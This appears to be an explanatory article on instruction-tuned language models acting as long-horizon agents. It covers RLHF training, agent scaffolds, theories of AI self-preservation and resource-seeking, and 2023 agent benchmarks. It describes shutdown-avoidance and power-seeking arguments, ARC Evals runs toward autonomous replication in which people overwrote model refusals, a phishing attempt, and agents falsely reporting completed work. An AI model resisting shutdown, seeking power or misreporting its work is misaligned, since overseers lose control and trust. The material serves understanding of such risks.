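# Instruction-tuned language models as long-horizon agents

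## What instruction tuning trains, and what theorists meant by an agent

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, which means training it further on example replies and human ratings until it follows requests. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made this kind of assistant familiar. In 2023 and 2024 many people connected such models to software that let them act, gave them a long-term goal such as earning money or finishing a project, and left them to pursue it. The models usually failed, and many observers concluded that the goal-directed agents that writers on AI risk had described did not yet exist.

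That conclusion combines three claims: that models cannot complete long tasks, that they do not keep pursuing a goal someone gives them, and, as people inferred from the first two, that the agents theorists warned about do not exist. Any of these can be true while another is false. For example, a model might pursue its goal for days but lack the skill to reach it. A model might also finish a week's worth of programming without having any aim beyond the assignment. Judging the claims requires knowing what training prepared these models to do and what the theorists meant by an agent.

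### Training on single replies

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, much of it from the internet. They adjust the network's parameters (its internal numerical weights) so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The model learns a great deal about language and the world, since both help with prediction, but this does not make it an assistant. A web page that opens with a question may continue with the answer or with five more questions, and a good predictor has to allow for both. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave this mismatch between predicting text and following instructions as their reason for a second stage of training. Working at OpenAI, they tuned the company's GPT-3 models, the largest of which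 had 175 billion parameters, and called the tuned versions InstructGPT.

Their method had three steps. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked replies that the models had produced, between four and nine for each prompt. A ranking of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so six pairs for four replies and 36 for nine. From these pairs the researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single number r(x, y). They minimised the average over all pairs of

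−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where y_w is the reply the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a person would prefer the first reply. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of two points means a probability of about 88%.

In the third step the reward model took over from the contractors. The language model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model's parameters toward answers with higher scores. The quantity to maximise was

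r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ),

where π_SFT is the model as it stood after the first step and π_RL is the model in training. The second term is a penalty for moving far from the imitation of human replies. Without it, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. This use of human ratings goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "instruction tuning" here covers all three steps.

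The method worked very well for its purpose. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes ChatGPT as the product of the same three steps, applied to the newer GPT-3.5.

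For long tasks, it matters that the model was rewarded after each single answer. Ouyang and colleagues call their third step a "bandit environment", in which the model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. There are no later steps for the answer to help or hinder. The prompts suited this arrangement. Nearly half of them (45.6%) asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% called for brainstorming and 8.4% were chat, with smaller shares for tasks such as rewriting and summarizing. One sample prompt asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A contractor can rate such a list by reading it, and the score doesn't depend on whether any of the ideas would have helped three months later.

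*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, formalizes the same point. Tuning on preferences is a decision problem with a horizon of T = 1, meaning one state (the prompt), one action (the reply) and one reward. In agentic reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for the outcome of a whole multi-step attempt with tools, so T is greater than 1. At each step t the model partially observes the state of the world s_t and picks an action a_t, and the world moves to a new state with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the model acts for N turns before the environment returns a single score between 0 and 1 for the entire attempt. An early step, such as copying a file before changing it, can then be rewarded because the attempt succeeded twenty steps later, which was impossible when training on single replies.

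An instruction-tuned model may still succeed at long tasks. Pretraining text is full of plans, logbooks, repair manuals and accounts of people who pursued something for years. Skills also generalize beyond the examples in the tuning data. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were very rare among its tuning prompts. The structure of the reward is a reason to expect weakness over many steps, but how much weakness has to be tested.

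### From replies to actions

A model on its own returns text and stops. To make it act, programmers put it in a scaffold, or harness, which is software that runs the model in a loop, executes the actions it writes and stores its notes. The usual pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which prompted a language model to alternate between thoughts and actions. An action calls an outside tool and returns an observation, while a thought only adds text that influences what the model writes next. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, still describes this cycle as the foundation of the field, with each tool result added to the text that the model reads in the next round.

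Suppose a shopkeeper asks for the total sales in March, and the scaffold offers tools for listing a folder, opening a file and adding up figures. The loop might run as follows.

| Round | Observation: what the model reads | Action: what the model writes | Result: what the scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request and the list of tools | A note that it needs the March figures; a command to list the folder | Two file names, "march" and "march_corrected" |
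| 2 | All of the above | A note that the corrected file probably replaces the other; a command to open it | 31 daily figures, with a blank for 14 March |
| 3 | All of the above | A note that one day is missing; a command to open the older file | The older figures, including one for 14 March |
| 4 | All of the above | A command to add up the corrected figures plus the missing day | The total |
| 5 | All of the above | An answer to the shopkeeper, with a remark about the gap | Nothing; the loop ends |

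The shopkeeper never mentioned a second file. The blank on 14 March led the model to it. According to *SemaClaw*, the loop's main advantage is that an unexpected result can redirect the next step without a person stepping in. The same mechanism also lets mistakes persist, because a wrong figure from round two would stay in the record and the model would read it as fact in every later round.

*ReAct* obtained this behaviour mainly by prompting, with a few worked examples placed before the task. It also reported some first experiments with additional training and named reinforcement learning as a promising complement. In the tests of 2023, the loop around the model was therefore new, but the model itself came from a training process that had rewarded single replies.

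Any such test also measures the model and its scaffold together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports as a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. So an agent may fail because of its scaffold, for example because the scaffold cut its notes short.

Chen and colleagues also object to a confusion of terms that has muddied much of this literature. People use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably, although the three describe different things:

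- The horizon belongs to the task. It is the number of dependent steps needed to get from the start to the end.
- The context window belongs to the model. It is the amount of text the model can read at once.
- Memory belongs to the whole system. It concerns whether information from one step or session is still available in a later one, be it in the text itself, in an external store or in the model's parameters.

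Context length, task horizon and lasting memory vary independently. Finding one clause in a 600-page contract takes a long context window but a very short horizon. Sorting ten thousand photographs into albums takes a very long horizon, but a short context window is enough if the scaffold keeps a running summary and discards the rest. A chatbot that stores a user's food allergies has lasting memory even if it never does a long task. A larger context window therefore does not prove that a model can work for longer, though it often helps.

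The term "time horizon" sounds similar but has a different meaning. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled human would take. Such measurements work best on checkable tasks, where a program or a clear rule can decide whether the attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues include a checkable criterion in their definition of a task, but much valuable work does not meet that definition. Developing a business strategy or a line of research, for example, is a judgment task, which only an expert can assess, often late and often in disagreement with other experts. Much of the work that theorists of AI risk had in mind was of this kind.

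### The agents that theorists described

Programmers today call almost any model run in a loop an agent. The theorists used the word more strictly, and the earliest of them wrote long before conversational language models existed.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro argued that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, regardless of what the goal is or how engineers built the system. His example in the 2007 paper is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so if it ranks its options by how much good chess will follow, it must rank allowing a shutdown very low and will act to prevent one, even if no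 programmer gave it a wish to survive. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces Omohundro's whole case to this inference.

Omohundro derived the other drives in the same way. The robot can play more chess with more computers and energy, so it will try to acquire them. Better software would improve every future game, so it will try to improve itself. A future version with a different goal would neglect chess, so it will protect its current goal. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

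This rests on an argument about rationality. According to the expected utility theorem in economics, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one journey after another and end up where he started. Competitors and natural selection penalise only the inconsistencies they encounter, but Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to find and remove its own. This expectation extends his claim from some systems to nearly all sufficiently powerful ones, and it depends on the machine being able to rewrite itself. The narrower inference about the off switch requires less. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the present moment and a model of the world that includes itself and its off switch, and it must choose its actions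 based on their predicted consequences.

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its current name and a more careful form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and restated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The paper defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom listed five: preserving themselves, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their cognition, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

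By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His argument mainly requires a system to have that skill and a final goal that extends into the future. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He remarked that nobody feels a drive to file a tax return, although filing it serves almost any goal a person might have. He also attached conditions that popular versions of the argument tend to drop. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent without the technology to turn raw resources into something useful may find that collecting them is not worth the effort. A more intelligent agent is also more likely to recognise what would serve its goals, so he concentrated on the superintelligent case. His thesis is therefore compatible with a weak system that makes no attempt to gather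 resources.

The inference from "useful for many goals" to "likely to be pursued" is open to dispute. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support it. Bostrom defines an intermediate goal as convergent if reaching it raises the chances of achieving the final one. On that reading, many things promote many goals by a tiny amount. An agent asked to correct a spelling mistake would have slightly better odds with a second computer in reserve, but that does not mean it will try to get one. The strength of the incentive depends on how large the final goal is and how much effort the detour takes.

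Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, took up this gap in 2020. He accepted that some intermediate goals are widely useful, but argued that the danger arises only with agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to profit from them and that follow such reasoning even to extreme outcomes. Ngo broke this goal-directed agency into six components, each a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
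- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the one plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts the plan when circumstances change.

A system can score high on some of these and low on others. Ngo also distinguished the objective for which designers select a system from the system's own goals; insects, for example, serve their colony without any notion of doing so. He thought agency would not simply emerge from high intelligence but would need to be selected for during training, and he could imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer yet have none of the six components. But he also saw reasons that agency might develop,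 since training in open-ended environments rewards systems that think further ahead, and companies have commercial reasons to prefer more agentic products. Applied to the InstructGPT method, his argument suggests that rewarding single replies would produce little goal-directed agency, and that more would develop once developers reward long attempts.

The most precise conditions come from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He named Ngo's analysis as probably the closest to his own. Carlsmith's argument has six premises and ends in human disempowerment. He first put the probability of that outcome by 2070 at roughly 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in a May 2022 update. Only the first premise describes the agents, which have three properties.

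Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, business or military strategy, or persuasion. Agentic planning means the system uses models of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and carries them out. Strategic awareness means those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and would use that knowledge in its planning.

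Carlsmith did not assume that the system's objectives are simple, long-term or constant across circumstances, that it plans in every situation, or that it maximises expected utility. A system that plans only when someone gives it a task still qualifies. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, also meets the planning condition, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. An ordinary chess program, unlike Omohundro's robot, has no representation of its off switch and therefore no reason to protect it.

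Carlsmith argued that a system like GPT-3 is not an agentic planner even if it produces an excellent business plan on request, because it does not produce the plan in order to choose actions that promote its own objectives. A scaffold makes this line harder to draw. In the example of the March sales, the model's notes come before its commands and shape them, and the commands have effects. For such cases, Carlsmith asks whether the system comes close enough to planning with a model of the world that one can predict its behaviour on that basis, whatever goes on inside. In 2021 he thought existing AI systems did not plan, lacked strategic awareness, or both. He gave a probability of about 65% that before 2070 it would become possible and affordable to build the agents he was worried about.

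### Five questions to put to a system

The four accounts overlap only partly. None provides a ready-made test, but they raise five questions that evidence can address.

1. Does the system complete long tasks? Carlsmith's advanced capability implies it, since research and strategy consist of long chains of dependent steps, and so do Ngo's planning and flexibility. Failure here has several possible causes, among them lack of skill, a poor scaffold and loss of the goal.

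2. Does it keep a goal across steps and settings? Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable agents to guard their goals, and Ngo listed coherence. The failure to look for is goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long run. A related quantity is goal-directedness: how far a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it was given. Carlsmith's definition is more lenient, as he does not require constancy across circumstances.

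3. Does it choose useful intermediate goals unprompted? This is instrumental convergence in observable form. "Unprompted" is essential, because a model that gathers money after an instruction to gather money has shown obedience. The question also covers harmless cases, such as saving a backup, as well as the power-seeking ones.

4. Does it understand its own situation? Ngo's self-awareness and Carlsmith's strategic awareness both demand this. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument with a related precondition, situational awareness: some systems will know that they are AI and will be able to tell training from deployment. A model can have that knowledge and never use it in a plan, so an exam on the facts settles only half of the matter.

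5. Does it have ends beyond those it was given? A harmful outcome in these theories usually requires objectives that differ from what people intended. It is the hardest of the five to answer from behaviour, since a model that oversteps its instructions may have an aim of its own or may have carried the assigned one too far.

The first question corresponds to the first part of the 2023 claim, that models cannot complete long tasks, and the second to the second part. The third part, that the theorists' agents do not exist, depends on all five questions. The original inference was weakest here. Poor results on long tasks are evidence against advanced capability, but a system can plan toward a goal over five steps and lose track of it over fifty. Success on long tasks would not show that such agents exist either, because a system can finish very long assignments with no goals except those in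 its instructions.

The answers also depend on which models one examines. In 2023, "instruction-tuned model" meant a model trained with the InstructGPT method, which rewards single replies. The leading assistants of 2026 still go through that kind of tuning, but their developers have added agentic reinforcement learning, which rewards whole attempts at a task. These assistants are still instruction-tuned in the literal sense, but they are a different kind of system from the ones that failed in 2023, so findings about one kind do not automatically apply to the other.

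## The 2023 tests of GPT-4 and other models given goals in a loop

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks programmers were running it in a loop. Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT on 30 March, and Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI on 2 April. Both programs were scaffolds around OpenAI's existing models, with no further training.

An AutoGPT user entered a name and role for the agent, a main objective and up to five subgoals. The model broke the objective into subtasks and worked through them in order, searching the web and saving files without further instructions. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks. The model did the task at the top, added new tasks based on the result and reordered the list. According to *Igniting Language Intelligence* (2023), a survey of language agents, BabyAGI relied on prompting alone and looked up earlier results by vector search, which finds stored texts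 similar in meaning to a query.

People asked AutoGPT for market research, software, business plans and podcasts. One user had it compare headphones and write a summary, and another had it collect recent news and outline a podcast episode. AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub, the main code-sharing site. But many runs went badly. The agent got stuck in loops, which developers attributed to poor memory, since it repeated subtasks when it had no record of trying them. It also invented facts and then built on them, because most of the feedback it had was its own earlier output. When Will Knight, a journalist at *Wired*, asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one.

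Loops also cost money. OpenAI charged at least $0.03 for every 1,000 tokens that GPT-4 read and $0.06 for every 1,000 that it wrote. At those rates, a step in which the model read 6,000 tokens and wrote 500 cost 21 cents, and repeating it fifty times without making progress cost more than ten dollars.

The most notorious run was ChaosGPT, in which a user told AutoGPT to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos, control people through manipulation and attain immortality. The agent reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted contemptuous tweets about humankind, and nothing more came of it. The user could easily give the agent a dangerous goal, and it took a few steps consistent with that goal, but it was far from competent enough to achieve it. The episode is not evidence that models seek power unprompted, because the user had asked for global dominance.

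### Open-ended tasks at ARC Evals

Anecdotes from users can't establish a success rate, since people mostly share the runs that amaze or amuse them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first careful tests, run by ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team wanted to know how close models were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to earn money, buy computing power, install copies of themselves and change strategy when one failed. They chose twelve tasks that they considered easier than this, so failure would suggest that models were still far from that ability.

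The researchers built four agents. Three used GPT-4, one of them a pre-release version, and the fourth used Anthropic's Claude. The simplest scaffold let the model write down its reasoning and run commands on a server. The others also let it browse the web and delegate subtasks to fresh copies of itself. A person watched each run and classed the outcome as complete, partially complete or not complete.

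Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partially succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up the number of valid votes in an Austrian election, and one listed the ten most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing an existing language model on a rented server.

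In one of the hardest tasks, a GPT-4 agent had to obtain a Harvard student's login details with a deceptive email. The student had consented to the test, and the researchers intercepted all messages. The agent took more than a hundred actions. It had a copy of itself do the background research but did not mention that the student was at Harvard, so the copy researched a different person with the same name. The agent then wrote an email based on the wrong person's interests. To imitate the university's login page, it summarised the real page and wrote a new one from the summary, but the new page looked nothing like the original. Finally, it tried to rent web space and got stuck clicking the wrong element on a sign-up form.

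The overall plan and many of these steps were sensible, but the agent failed because it didn't notice when a step had gone wrong. More generally, Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but could not overcome the difficulties that came up.

Another run gives evidence about whether these systems understood their own situation. The Claude agent had to make sure that its scaffolding program would restart after a crash. It guessed wrongly where the program was stored, wrote a restart script for that location, and tested the script by issuing a command to kill the running program. The program on the server was a harmless stand-in that the researchers had put there. If it had been the real one, the agent would have shut itself down with no working way to restart.

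The study deliberately measured only what the agents could do, not what they were inclined to do. The prompts told the GPT-4 agents that their ultimate goal was to control as many resources as possible, and told Claude to gain resources and survive. Any pursuit of resources in these runs was therefore following instructions, as it was with ChaosGPT. When a model refused a step as unethical, the person overseeing the run replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. This happened ten times in the run with the deceptive email.

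### Tests with an answer key

Twelve tasks are too few to rank models or track progress. Between summer 2023 and early 2024, several groups published larger sets of checkable tasks, including SWE-bench, which uses bugs in real software. The scores below are for models from that period.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight settings: an operating system, a database, a large network of linked facts, a card game, lateral thinking puzzles, a simulated household, an online shop and general web browsing. A typical task took between five and 35 turns. GPT-4 came first in six of the eight settings, but its results varied widely. It completed 78% of the household tasks, such as putting a pan on the dining table, compared with 42.4% of the operating system tasks and 32.0% of the database tasks. In the puzzles, where the model works out a hidden story by asking yes-or-no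 questions, it recovered 16.6% of the plot. On an overall scale where the average model scores 1, GPT-4 scored 4.01, the eight commercial models averaged 2.15 and the 19 openly available models averaged 0.51. Liu and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4 was not yet usable as an agent in practice.

These scores compare models with each other. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) also tested people. They built working copies of four kinds of website (a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing an online store) and wrote 812 tasks for them. In one, the agent must find the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan an efficient route between them and add it to a document in a code project. A program checks the result, for example whether the document now contains the route, so any way of reaching the goal counts. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks.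 Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample, taking 110 seconds per task on average.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at groups of tasks that differed only in their details. An agent that had learned a procedure should be able to repeat it with a new name or date. GPT-4 completed every task in only four of 61 such groups. It might copy one named code project but fail to copy all of a company's projects, which requires repeating the same few clicks.

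The gap between people and models was widest on *GAIA* (2023), a set of 466 questions. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, looked for questions that are simple but tedious for people. An easy one asks how many patients took part in a particular acne trial, according to a US government website. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system must identify the one who looks smaller, find the group of astronauts he trained with, and work out which member of that group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was. People got 92% of the questions right, taking from six minutes on the simplest to 17 on the most complex. GPT-4 with plugins, which let it use outside tools, got 15%. Even with tools, it never exceeded 30% on the easiest of the three levels, and it scored zero on the hardest.

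*Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent framework, reports that AutoGPT averaged 5% on GAIA, against 4% for plain GPT-4. The loop raised the score on the easiest level (15.05% against 9.68%) but lowered it on the middle level (0.63% against 1.89%), where questions take roughly five to ten steps.

GAIA also shows how quickly such results went out of date. The top entry in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 and which answered 64.8% of the 165 public questions correctly. The comparison with 15% is rough, because the public questions are a different selection from the full set and their answers are public. But these differences are very unlikely to explain a rise this large within two years, and the 2025 models are no longer current either.

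*TravelPlanner* (2024) addressed a weakness of the earlier tests, which mostly checked for a single objective with a fixed answer. The model had to gather information with several tools and write a travel plan that met both the user's requirements and commonsense ones. The benchmark has 1,225 requests, grouped by trip length and number of hard constraints. It tests whether a model can meet several conditions at once, since a plan with a suitable hotel for every night may still fail because the whole trip costs too much.

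### Single tasks and combinations of them

Long tasks usually also contain hard steps, so all of these tests mix the difficulty of length with the difficulty of individual steps. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) separated the two by combining tasks that agents could already do. It started from MiniWoB, an older collection of simplified web pages with tasks such as ticking boxes, entering a password or closing a dialog window. People succeed at 93.5% of these tasks, and by 2023 the best language model agents had reached that level.

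The new test, CompWoB, consists of 50 combinations of tasks. Twenty join two easy tasks, ten join three, and five join four to eight. Another five lead from one page to the next, such as from a login form to an email program, and the last ten pair an easy task with a somewhat harder one. The researchers linked the instructions with "and then". A run counted as a success only if the agent completed every part in the right order. Each agent had 100 runs at each combination.

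The three agents tested all worked by prompting. One criticised and revised its plan before acting, one wrote its plan as a computer program, and one first translated the page and the instructions into a simpler form. The agents received worked examples of the single tasks but not of the combinations. They averaged 94.0% on single tasks but, with GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, only 24.9% on combinations.

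The combinations were short, with an average run taking 7.2 steps, compared with 3.6 for a single task. Combining the tasks must have made each one harder for the agents, because the drop is larger than small independent risks would produce. An agent with an independent 94% chance of completing each part would still complete eight in a row 61% of the time, and 40 of the 50 combinations had only two or three parts. The agents often left out intermediate steps or used the wrong kind of action. One agent, told to select an option called "yE" and then enter "Juan" in a text field, typed both into the field. Success rates tended to be lower when instructions were longer (a correlation of −0.58) and when page elements were more deeply nested (−0.43).

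When the researchers described the same steps in reverse order, as in "click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button", the average fell further, to 18.0%. The worked examples had all listed the steps in the order they should be carried out, and the agents apparently followed that pattern.

Stronger models raised the success rate on the combinations, but only to an average of 42.3% across the three agents. The agent that revised its own plans did best, rising from 28.7% to 56.0% with GPT-4. Furuta and colleagues also tested much smaller models, of at most three billion parameters, trained on demonstrations of the single tasks. Their success rate fell from 85.4% on the single tasks to 54.8% on the combinations, a much smaller drop, and the best of them reached 61.5%. Training on the single tasks thus made behaviour more reliable over several steps. The general model coped better with unfamiliar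 wording. When the instructions came in reverse order, the best GPT-4 agent reached 43.5% and the best small model 34.3%.

### How the runs failed

Most failures in these tests fall into five kinds. The examples are from the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, except the invalid action, which is from AgentBench.

| Kind of failure | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the goal | Works on something other than the assigned task, or drops part of it | Told to write a new agent program, it gives advice on how one might do so |
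| Repeating an action | Issues the same command or click again with no new information | It cannot fix a failing command for a Bitcoin wallet and keeps issuing it |
| False claim of completion | Reports a result that it did not produce | Asked for a company's new employees, it invents names and email addresses |
| Invalid action | Writes something that the scaffold cannot carry out | In the simulated household, it picks an action that is not on the list of options |
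| No recovery after an error | Misreads the cause of a setback, or gives up | It wrongly concludes that its login details for a phone service are invalid |

These kinds of failure often occur together. For example, an agent misreads an error message, tries a fix that can't work and then repeats it. For one of the four agents at ARC Evals, more than half of the failed tasks ended in such a loop. Some of the other failures look like habits of a chat assistant, because giving advice on a task, or describing the steps without taking them, would pass for a good reply in a conversation.

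Liu and colleagues counted how runs ended across the models they tested. In 82.5% of the puzzles and 67.9% of the tasks with linked facts, the model ran out of turns or began to repeat itself. Invalid actions ended 64.1% of the household runs, and output in the wrong format ended 53.3% of the database runs. Many of the models were small and weak, so these shares make the leading ones look worse than they were. The shares also don't show how many answers were wrong, since the researchers counted any run that ended normally as "completed". Three quarters of the runs on operating system tasks ended normally, but even GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the tasks in that category.

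The failures are much better evidence about skill than about whether a model keeps to a goal. In both AgentBench and the ARC Evals study, the scaffold included the opening instructions in the model's input at every step, even after dropping older parts of the record, so the models rarely had to remember what they were supposed to do. The agent that researched the wrong student lacked this safeguard when it went wrong, because a new copy of the model saw only the description an earlier copy had written. Most tasks were also short by human standards, a matter of minutes. A test of goal drift would need much longer runs, in which other aims compete with the original one.

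### Whether the scores understated the models

One objection to these results is that they were only lower bounds on what the models could do, since a weak scaffold (the software around a model) can hold a model back. Kinniment and colleagues raised this objection to their own study. They wrote that their results did not put an upper limit on the risk from a model, and they were confident that someone could build a much better browsing tool.

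WebArena provides the clearest evidence for the objection. Some of its tasks are impossible, for example because the shop doesn't publish the phone number the user wants, so Zhou and colleagues at first told the models to stop if they believed a task could not be done. With this hint, GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. When the researchers removed it, GPT-4's success rate on feasible tasks rose from 8.63% to 13.02%, and its overall rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, the best result they reported for it. This single instruction, meant to make the model more honest, had reduced its successes on feasible tasks by about a third.

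AgentBench deliberately used a simple setup. Liu and colleagues used the simplest common form of step-by-step prompting, allowed no repeated attempts, and cut the record of each run to about 3,500 tokens, while the GPT-4 version in two of the ARC Evals agents could read about 32,000. In the database tasks, a single formatting mistake ended the run, though a different scaffold could have returned an error message and let the model try again.

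Scaffolds continued to matter for later models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% on GAIA in one scaffold at low reasoning effort, for $73, and 55.8% in another at high effort, for $185.

Other features of the tests favoured the models. At ARC Evals, people overrode refusals that would have ended some runs, and the researchers had developed their scaffolds partly on tasks from the same set, which may have inflated the results. Better prompts produced gains that were small compared with the remaining shortfall. Removing the hint in WebArena raised GPT-4's score from about 12% to 14%, while students scored 78%. In CompWoB, three different ways of prompting GPT-3.5 all did poorly on the combinations. The objection is therefore correct about the logic of the tests, but the scaffolds of 2023 account for only a modest part of the measured shortfall.

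Training was a more promising route. Kinniment and colleagues found that the released GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned further to be helpful and harmless but not for such work, completed a few more of their tasks than the earlier version. In AgentBench, a 13-billion-parameter model tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT scored 0.93, while another model built on the same base scored 0.77. Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get the GPT-4 or Claude of that time close to autonomous replication without further training. They also expected that further training could make the existing models substantially more competent as agents, even if the training had a different purpose.

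## Why good single answers did not add up to long tasks

An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most long tasks. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that the agent can never repair a mistake. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes at that rate:

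n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 22 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 223 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew the optimistic conclusion that a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows in a test of single answers but makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Toby Ord's half-life model of agents also assumes a constant risk of failure.

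Success rates fall in a similar way when a task has many conditions that must all hold at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, notes that GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for only 0.6% of the trips in TravelPlanner, although it met individual requirements far more often. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%.

The formula does not explain all the failures in 2023. When Furuta and colleagues combined simple web tasks into longer ones, the success rate fell much further than it would have if errors were independent. Being partway through a task somehow made the next step harder.

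### LeCun's argument and the chance of repair

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula to argue that language models could never become reliable. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In slides for a January 2024 lecture, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. At e = 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

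LeCun (2025) showed the slide again at a New York University seminar in September 2025 (reported in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). This version included the words "assuming independence of errors".

Even if its assumptions hold, the argument sets no particular limit on length, because for any given length some error rate is low enough to make a correct output likely. LeCun accepted that training could lower e, but argued that no rate above zero is low enough for every length. This is true, but it is also true of people. An author makes mistakes on most pages and still finishes a correct book by revising it.

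The assumption that errors are permanent therefore matters most. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors are independent and unrecoverable when a verifier, such as a program that checks the output, guides the model. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself.

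A small change to the formula shows how much repair is worth. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors, its effective error rate is e(1 − r), and the length becomes

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e(1 − r)).

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps, repairing nine out of ten errors raises the task length at which it succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would have the same effect. Some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting a file that has no backup, so the maximum value of r, the share of errors repaired, depends on the task.

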